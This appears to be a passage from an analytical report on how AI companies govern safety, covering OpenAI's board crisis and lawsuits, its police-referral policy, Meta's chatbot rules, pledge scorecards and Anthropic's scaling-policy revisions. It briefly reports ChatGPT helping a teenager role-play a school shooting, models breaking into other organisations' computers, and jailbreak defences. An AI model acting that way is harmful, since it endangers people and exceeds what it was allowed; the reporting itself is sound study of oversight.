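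The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had formal authority to overrule anyone. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, testified that the nonprofit's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on management keeping the directors informed. She said that by 2023 they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to Khaleej Times, Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with McCauley's on this point.

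Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year before the directors acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He gathered some seventy pages of Slack messages and other records for his fellow directors, according to an April 2026 New Yorker investigation discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Sutskever was building a case, so the collection is a poor guide to how Altman usually behaved. It does suggest that the directors got their most important information from a dissatisfied insider, much as they had with the Indian tests.

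OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the company's main investor, objected, and most of the employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to profit from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. Altman was back in less than a week, and McCauley, one of the directors, resigned. The directors never described the dismissal as a decision about the safety of a particular model, so it does not show that they tried to stop a release and failed. But they had used their strongest power in a dispute that included his candour about safety, and opposition from Microsoft and the staff overturned the decision.

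Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the new directors did not have the same kind of safety experience as those they replaced, and that the company's focus shifted from research toward commercial products during her years there. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded both her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. OpenAI gave members of both teams a chance to find other jobs in the company, but Campbell left because she saw no role doing the work she wanted to do.

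Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that developing commercial AI products takes large amounts of computing power, of the kind OpenAI bought through its deals with Microsoft, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI would say that a laboratory without revenue cannot afford to study the most capable models. Campbell could describe the change in priorities from her own experience, but she was less well placed to know why the leadership had made it. A company that closes a specialist team may have moved the team's work elsewhere or stopped it.

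OpenAI's lawyers argued that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit foundation still controlled it, and that Musk had sued only after founding a competitor, xAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), they also said he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, told the court they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm. These arguments address Musk's claim about the charity but not Murati's account of what Altman told her.

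On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted their advisory verdict. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that California law gave Musk three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Because he had missed these deadlines, the jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the nonprofit. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI paid no damages, but its executives had to answer publicly for decisions they had made in private. A company preparing to sell shares to the public may want to avoid that even when it expects to win.

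### When OpenAI reports users to the police

OpenAI's lawyers were directly involved in deciding when to tell the police about a violent user. According to a Wall Street Journal report, which was based on people familiar with the discussions and summarised by Mint, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and agree on criteria for referring users to law enforcement. OpenAI was making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, and the investigators wanted to make far more. The legal team argued that users should have more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed inside the company.

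Two of the cases involved teenagers. OpenAI had reported one of them, a Tennessee high-school student whose conversations with ChatGPT looked like preparation for an attack on a school. It did not report a student in Texas who asked ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school, pictures of himself with a gun, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. According to the Journal's sources, ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours, suggesting where he should enter the building and what he should say when the police came. The employees who described the case knew of no violence he had committed since.

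Privacy was an ethical concern in the dispute between the investigators and the lawyers, so the dispute was not simply about saving lives versus protecting the company. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, and some may be working through violent thoughts they will never act on. OpenAI pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family. If users came to expect such visits, some who needed help might stop asking for it.

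Suppose investigators flag 1,000 alarming accounts in a year, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone. If OpenAI refers the 20 most alarming accounts, it might catch two of the five and send the police to 18 people who would have hurt nobody. If it refers 300, it might catch four of the five and send the police to 296 harmless people. The wider policy adds two chances to prevent an attack and 278 needless visits. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but they might hesitate if the police could do little with a vague warning, or if officers sometimes hurt the people they were checking on. These figures are invented, and the real ones would matter a great deal, but an investigator and a privacy advocate could agree on the numbers and still disagree in good faith about the policy.

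The law left OpenAI largely free to decide whether to alert the authorities. The federal Stored Communications Act allows but does not require a provider to give users' messages to the authorities when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. (Providers do have to report apparent child sexual abuse material.) Since *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976, California courts have expected a therapist to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, but whether a chatbot company has a similar duty is an open question. OpenAI had not promised much either, saying publicly in August 2025 that it "may" refer a user to law enforcement if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

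Neither a statute nor a firm promise settled when OpenAI should report users, so its leaders relied on their own judgment. The reported account does not include the legal risks the team weighed. The lawyers may have feared privacy complaints, or worried that reporting many users would bring the company more blame for each one it missed. But legal risk alone could equally have justified more referrals, since a family whose child has been shot is a far more sympathetic plaintiff than a user who resents being reported. In a September 2025 post, Altman argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like those between a patient and a doctor. Privacy also suits the business, because people will confide less in a chatbot they think might report them. Conscience, legal caution and revenue could each have led OpenAI to the same policy.

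Privacy is a reason not to call the police, but it does not explain why ChatGPT kept helping a teenager rehearse a massacre in the Texas case. OpenAI could have prevented that without telling anyone outside the company. If the model had refused, the people in the meeting might have had less to argue about.

In another case, a user called Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in 2025. Some employees saw this as a sign of real violence and wanted to alert the police. OpenAI closed the account, but its leaders decided not to alert them. Eight people died the following February in a shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and Van Rootselaar was the alleged attacker. Families of the victims have filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. Altman apologised to the community in a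 letter for not alerting the police.

The suits depend on what OpenAI knew. Its staff had read the conversations and argued for a warning, which gives the families better evidence than if nobody had looked. But the families would still have to prove that a report would have prevented the attack, and Canadian police might have found no grounds to act on an account that OpenAI had closed months earlier.

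OpenAI says it has since strengthened its procedures and would refer the same account today. It told the Canadian government about the changes before the end of February, some weeks before the families filed those seven suits, so the suits themselves did not prompt the changes. But the company could see them coming, and Canadian ministers were demanding answers. Its staff had also just learned that a user some of them had wanted to report was accused of killing eight people. One would expect the new policy from managers who feared a lawsuit, and also from managers who were horrified by the killings. OpenAI had favoured privacy when deciding whether to report users, and it changed that balance after the first case in which it went badly wrong in public.

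### Meta's chatbot rules

Lawyers and an ethicist both approved Meta's internal rules on chatbot behaviour. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from the rules, a document of more than 200 pages titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what behaviour to treat as acceptable when training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to tell a child that their body was a work of art, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false statements about public figures if they added a disclaimer.

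Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine but said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the approvals. Either senior reviewers had read the passages and approved them, or they had approved a long document without reading it closely. The second would be close to the symbolic compliance that Edelman found among employers.

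The same document barred chatbots from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend". Professional advice is a familiar source of lawsuits, and the drafters had evidently considered the exact wording. Romantic conversation between a chatbot and a child was a newer problem, with little case law when they wrote the rules. The drafters may have taken more care where the legal risk was known. This is only an inference, because privilege is likely to cover the lawyers' reasons, and people who write a long list of examples under time pressure also make mistakes.

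Emails from a child-safety suit that New Mexico's attorney general brought against Meta, reported by Reuters in January 2026, show more about who decided. Two years earlier, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to market chatbots that posed as minors for adults' romantic role-play. The phrase combines an ethical objection with a practical one, as people in such jobs often must to get managers to listen. In a later message, an employee recalled pushing hard for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off. The employee said that the AI group's leaders had refused and had told them the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's.

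Meta replied that New Mexico had picked its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have access to sexually explicit chatbots. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a chief executive can forbid the worst uses of a product and still reject a control that would reduce the number of people using it. On this evidence, the safety staff could advise and the chief executive decided, as the commercial explanation predicts. However, an employee's report of what other managers said about Zuckerberg's wishes is weaker evidence than an instruction from him.

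### Meta's lawyers and its research

Meta's researchers have made a more serious accusation, that lawyers altered or blocked studies that might have revealed harm to children. Four current and former employees gave Congress documents, which The Washington Post reported on in September 2025. Meta drew up new rules for studying sensitive subjects after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked its research on teenagers in 2021. The rules suggested that researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". GM had given its engineers similar advice about the word "defect", and lawyers had also given such advice to investigators of computer break-ins.

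Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, described an interview in Germany for a study of virtual reality. A mother said she did not let her sons talk to strangers in Meta's headsets. Her teenage son then said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors had the recording deleted. Meta answered that privacy rules require companies to delete information collected about children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

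That may well be legally correct. But Meta could have followed the privacy rules and still kept a written note of what the family reported, without identifying them. The deletion matters much more if Meta kept no such note, because a rule meant to protect children would then have helped erase evidence of a danger to them.

Meta called the researchers' examples a false narrative built from selected documents. It said its virtual reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, since the start of 2022. That figure is evidence against the charge that Meta stopped doing such research, but not against the charge that lawyers shaped what researchers could ask or conclude. Testing the second charge would require comparing drafts of the studies with the final versions.

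In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court ordered Meta to hand over several documents in which its lawyers had discussed research on teenagers. The District, which is suing Meta over harm to young users, had requested the documents, and Meta had claimed attorney-client privilege. Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes that privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. She found that the lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "button up" findings to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine and appropriate discussions and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

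The advice from Meta's lawyers is the strongest evidence in the record that legal exposure changed what a technology company was willing to know or write down, because a judge read it and did not have to rely on an employee's memory. The judge did so in an early dispute over evidence, and did not have to decide whether Meta had defrauded anyone. The advice concerned social media, so it shows more about how Meta's lawyers treat research on its users than about how they treat AI model tests, which its engineers cannot do without.

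In court filings that Reuters described in November 2025, American school districts allege that Meta dropped a study after it produced unwelcome results. Meta ran the 2020 study, code-named Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness than before. The filings say that Meta internally blamed negative press coverage for influencing the participants, and that one employee compared keeping quiet about the results to the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. A Meta spokesman said the company ended the study because its method was flawed.

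The objection has some merit, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and say so. A researcher who wanted the truth would usually respond with a better study. But a company can also drop a project because it is expensive or because nobody wants to hear the answer, and the school districts had a strong incentive to quote the most damaging messages they could find.

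### What lawsuits leave out

Litigation makes public the documents that one of the parties wanted to use. Musk's lawyers chose their excerpts of Murati's deposition to damage Altman, and New Mexico chose its emails to damage Zuckerberg. The companies could respond with their own records, but the ones that would best explain their reasoning are often privileged. In the deployment safety board episode, a single email from Kwon might establish what the lawyers had actually said, but the company would have to waive some of its privilege to produce it, which few general counsel would recommend.

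Press accounts of testimony can introduce errors. Khaleej Times quotes Murati as saying that Altman was "creating chaos" at OpenAI, while Bloomberg Government attributes the chaos to Musk. Judging by the rest of her testimony, she was much more likely referring to Altman.

Employees could correct some of this if they felt free to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended its decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). An employer has legitimate secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use. But Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about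 their safety incidents. If the dismissals do deter staff from speaking, an even larger share of the evidence will come from lawsuits.

Lawsuits also expose some companies more than others. Musk had a grievance against OpenAI and the money to pursue it for two years, and Meta has products that millions of children use. No comparable trial has yet exposed how Anthropic or Google DeepMind decides to release a model, so their cleaner record may reflect better conduct or fewer subpoenas. The cases against OpenAI and Meta that reach court are also those in which something went wrong or someone felt cheated. If a safety board delayed a launch by a month and the model then caused no trouble, no plaintiff would request the board's minutes.

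## Scorecards of commitments kept and commitments rewritten

Scorecards cover many companies, including those nobody has sued. Researchers take a list of promises, look for evidence that each company has kept them, and add up the results.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House pledge by July 2024. They divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on its wording, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

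Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments. The whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so the disagreements suggest that much of the pledge is open to interpretation. Ambiguous wording also complicated the later dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

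OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average score is 53% in Wang and colleagues' full paper but 52% in the abstract on the conference's website.

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
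| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

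The last row has two averages because the paper scores the software company Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for protecting weights, which gives an average of 17%. The detailed results give it full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Either way, most companies published almost nothing on the subject.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence of safety. Companies that make no images or audio earned the watermarking points automatically. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, but such reporting also advertises their products. Public reporting also counts for more than protecting model weights, because it has seven indicators instead of three.

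The study's bigger limitation is that it measures disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and score zero on them. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences, and lawyers may advise against detailed safety statements that could later support a deception claim. A company can also score well while behaving badly. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports, so Microsoft's tests of GPT-4 in India could not have lowered any company's score. They also gave credit for a good step even if the company undermined it elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

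OpenAI had the highest total score, but it did not earn the point for its trust and safety team, and that point matters more here than the total. The researchers found evidence only at Google and Inflection that such a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. A safety team's authority matters most when a precaution is expensive, and OpenAI had published too little to show that its team had any.

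The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed any company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Testing this would require scoring the same companies before they signed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, asks outside experts to grade AI companies. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its July 2026 index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had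 weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds.

The panel included prominent researchers who already had serious concerns about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and a panel that doubted those concerns might have graded more generously. The three companies that failed had not answered the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers that release their weights and leave customers to add safety controls. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

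The same change could raise a company's score on one of these scorecards and lower it on the other. A company that stops promising to pause but publishes far more about its risks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, should gain points for disclosure and lose points for commitment.

### What Anthropic's policy made it do

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. The policy matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons needed ASL-3 safeguards, which include measures to stop users from getting that help and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic could not put the required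 safeguards in place in time, it was supposed to pause.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Karnofsky helped develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He credits the policy with making it much harder to jailbreak the company's models (trick them into ignoring their restrictions) to get help with the weapons those safeguards target.

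Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky says they gave this work priority largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to run the classifiers cheaply inside products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and companies reselling access to the models had to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared public goal, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work. Karnofsky expects that without the policy, some teams would have cared and others would not, leaving the models easy to jailbreak.

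No American statute required these classifiers, so this is one of the clearer cases of a stated commitment changing a developer's behavior at some cost. Karnofsky has a conflict of interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But he was arguing for replacing the old policy, which gave him some reason to play down its achievements. He is also unsure that this protection deserved so much effort. The cost was bearable, since Anthropic (2026), in announcing the rewrite, described the ASL-3 safeguards as feasible to implement alone and at reasonable cost.

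The policy had a more mixed effect on security. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, according to its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Karnofsky says some people had thought the standard required Anthropic to prevent even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it activated the safeguards, and might otherwise have failed to meet its commitment.

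### Pressure on the risk assessments

The requirements attached to Anthropic's next thresholds looked much harder to meet. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models became capable enough, and that the leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

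Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable decisions. But the incentive resembles the one punitive damages give a carmaker to avoid safety studies, except that Anthropic created this penalty itself.

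The policy left room for judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of the policy's thresholds, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

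Karnofsky also warns that staff who consider a requirement unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its letter while neglecting its purpose. He describes this as a danger of strict rules, not as something Anthropic's employees have done. His closest example is Anthropic's effort to limit how quickly data could leave its network, a defence against copying of the model weights. He thinks this was a good bet, but worries that the emphasis on weights drew attention away from many small improvements that would have made the company more secure overall.

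Anthropic's self-review in October 2024 found cases where the letter of its policy had conflicted with the policy's purpose. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and said the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was minor, but doubling a deadline after missing it makes another breach less likely without necessarily making the developer more careful.

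### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The company stopped specifying safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models. It had planned to protect the weights of more dangerous models against theft by governments, but now lists this only as an industry-wide recommendation. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place and still commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

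In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if those pose significant additional risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, though Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments". If Anthropic decides to proceed partly because competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report. An independent reviewer must examine the report only in narrow circumstances, and Anthropic otherwise sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

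Anthropic said it made the change because tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. The policy's text, largely unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), emphasizes competition. Anthropic argues there that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

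Whether a pause would backfire in this way depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careful developer's models carry a 1% annual chance of catastrophe and a rival's carry 3%. If the careful developer pauses for a year, it removes its 1%, but the rival may gain customers and speed up. The world is safer if the rival's risk then rises to 3.5%, but less safe if it rises to 4.5%. Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic writes only that a pause "could" leave the world less safe, which is too weak to support its conclusion.

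Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. His explanation largely agrees with the company's, since the flaw he describes at greatest length is that the policy would have required a pause that competitors would not match. However, he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind would see a leader's pause as a chance to overtake it.

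Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it could pause even when the policy did not require a pause, and it authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. By November, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

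So far Anthropic has kept the new promises that outsiders can check most easily. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, six months after the first. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met a goal almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them. Success is less impressive when a company chooses goals it considers achievable and grades its own results. Karnofsky would answer that companies get more done with a demanding but reachable target than with an impossible one.

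The new policy faced a harder test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

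Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest about risk once an alarming conclusion no longer triggered drastic consequences, and this early declaration is consistent with that. It is equally consistent with a more cynical reading, in which Anthropic dropped a burdensome promise nine months before it would have had to keep it. Karnofsky says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at the corresponding threshold, but Anthropic has since changed the definition, so no one can be certain that the old threshold would have applied.

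Securities law may also have encouraged the declaration, which appeared in an amended prospectus as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. A company that misleads investors about an important risk in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so lawyers would have had a strong reason to include the declaration whatever the safety policy required.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause. Some recall employees telling them so, and say others chose jobs partly because they believed it. Karnofsky accepts that the policy gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that the policy said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

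That defence is correct about the text, but it addresses only part of the complaint. Anthropic made the 2026 change under its general power to amend, not under the exception for careless rivals. That power would have allowed it to remove any commitment for any reason. No model had yet forced a pause, so the change broke no specific requirement. But people who had joined or supported the company because they expected it to stop at a dangerous point lost what they had relied on.

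How much the change reduced safety depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Karnofsky does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Williams and Freund also thought it unlikely, which is partly why they came to see version 3.0 more favourably after a negative first reaction. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company won't honour.

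They also give a good reply to this argument. Openly breaking a promise to pause would draw more scrutiny from the public, and possibly from regulators, than publishing a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable danger and defends a release anyway. The old promise could therefore have had some value even if Anthropic was likely to break it. Karnofsky's prediction may also prove too pessimistic about small delays. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, though its policy no longer contained a commitment to pause.

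### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic reserved the right to relax its safeguards if competitors did less. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contained comparable clauses.

| Framework | What competitors would have to do | What the company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" develops AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its restrictions |
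| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer reaches, or is about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Keep ASL-3 protections, adding stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |

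Anthropic's exception was originally a response to an extreme emergency. A year later, it applied whenever a competitor was close to a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic made the lower level of protection its starting point. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor with more effective safeguards, provided the cost was comparable. Google DeepMind had taken a similar position a year earlier, describing certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry because they do much less good if only one company adopts them.

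OpenAI made its exception harder to use by saying it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. METR's original 2023 proposal was stricter about candour, as a company using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that statement, so the requirement would probably have deterred casual use.

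All these clauses weaken a promise when it is most expensive to keep. As in the earlier worked example, a safeguard costs a developer much more when less careful rivals can take its business. When several companies have such clauses, one careless competitor can release all the others from their promises.

A company that cares about safety might still want the exception because, as Anthropic says, pausing alone may achieve nothing. We can't tell from the wording whether a company has this motive or wants to protect revenue. The wording does show that these companies expected competition to test their commitments and decided in advance not to restrain themselves if their competitors didn't.

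### The White House accord

Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. They promised the internal controls, outside audits and board oversight described earlier, but face no penalties under the accord for falling short.

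Wang and colleagues had recommended that future pledges be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify compliance. The accord allows more verification than the 2023 pledge, which the White House announced without any way to monitor it. Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will learn much less if the company keeps the auditor's findings to itself. Because the accord mainly covers checking controls, a company could carry out every procedure in it and still release a model that its auditor considers dangerous.

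Anthropic had moved in the same direction in version 3.0 of its policy, from promising to stop towards promising to explain and submit to review. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not consider the accord enough. Two months after signing it, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover models developers use internally. Such rules would also bind his competitors, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of Anthropic's own caution.

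### Law or competition

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a month before version 3.0. The timing fits the prediction that a legally cautious company will cut back its promises once breaking them has legal consequences. But Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change about a year earlier, well before California enacted the law. Anthropic had also written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties, which reduced the legal reason to weaken the voluntary policy.

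The separate framework is better evidence of legal influence. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and will use other documents to address legal obligations that go further or differ. This is reasonable, but it means a regulator will mostly be checking a different text from the one Anthropic presents as its central safety commitment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the main policy and said it contained no binding provisions on the internal use of models. If he is right, Anthropic has kept its more ambitious promises in the document the law has less power to enforce, as a careful lawyer might advise, though its lawyers' actual advice is not public.

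The evidence for competition is more direct because Anthropic names it as the reason for the change. The company also told potential investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar constraints, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Prospectuses list risks broadly, so this shows only that the company considered such a slowdown plausible. But it is consistent with Karnofsky's account and the policy itself, and none of the company's three stated reasons for version 3.0 was legal.

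Competition explains what Anthropic removed better than what it added. A company interested only in speed could have deleted the pause commitment and added nothing. Anthropic also took on regular Risk Reports, which take a lot of work and could give plaintiffs a written record of dangers it knew about. It may have done so to preserve its reputation with customers and staff, or because the people who wrote the policy care about the risks. Either motive would make C in the inequality greater than zero, but neither was enough to preserve a promise that might have stopped development for years.

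The smaller revisions have more ordinary explanations. Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval after missing a deadline, and it narrowed its security standard when a stricter reading looked unachievable. An upcoming model launch may have made the second change more urgent, but there is no public evidence that it did, or that lawyers requested either revision.

Much less is known about the other companies. OpenAI's clause shows that it was thinking about rivals in 2025, and its August 2026 framework revision followed the Hugging Face breach, which created both legal and commercial pressure. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause. No insider has published an account like Karnofsky's of how either company made that decision, so competitive pressure, legal caution or an honest change of mind could each explain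 it.

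## Decisions where keeping a commitment was costly

A company reveals more about how much it values its promises when keeping them requires a sacrifice. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models, although the US government was threatening much of its business. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both suspended valuable work after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

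### Anthropic's refusal

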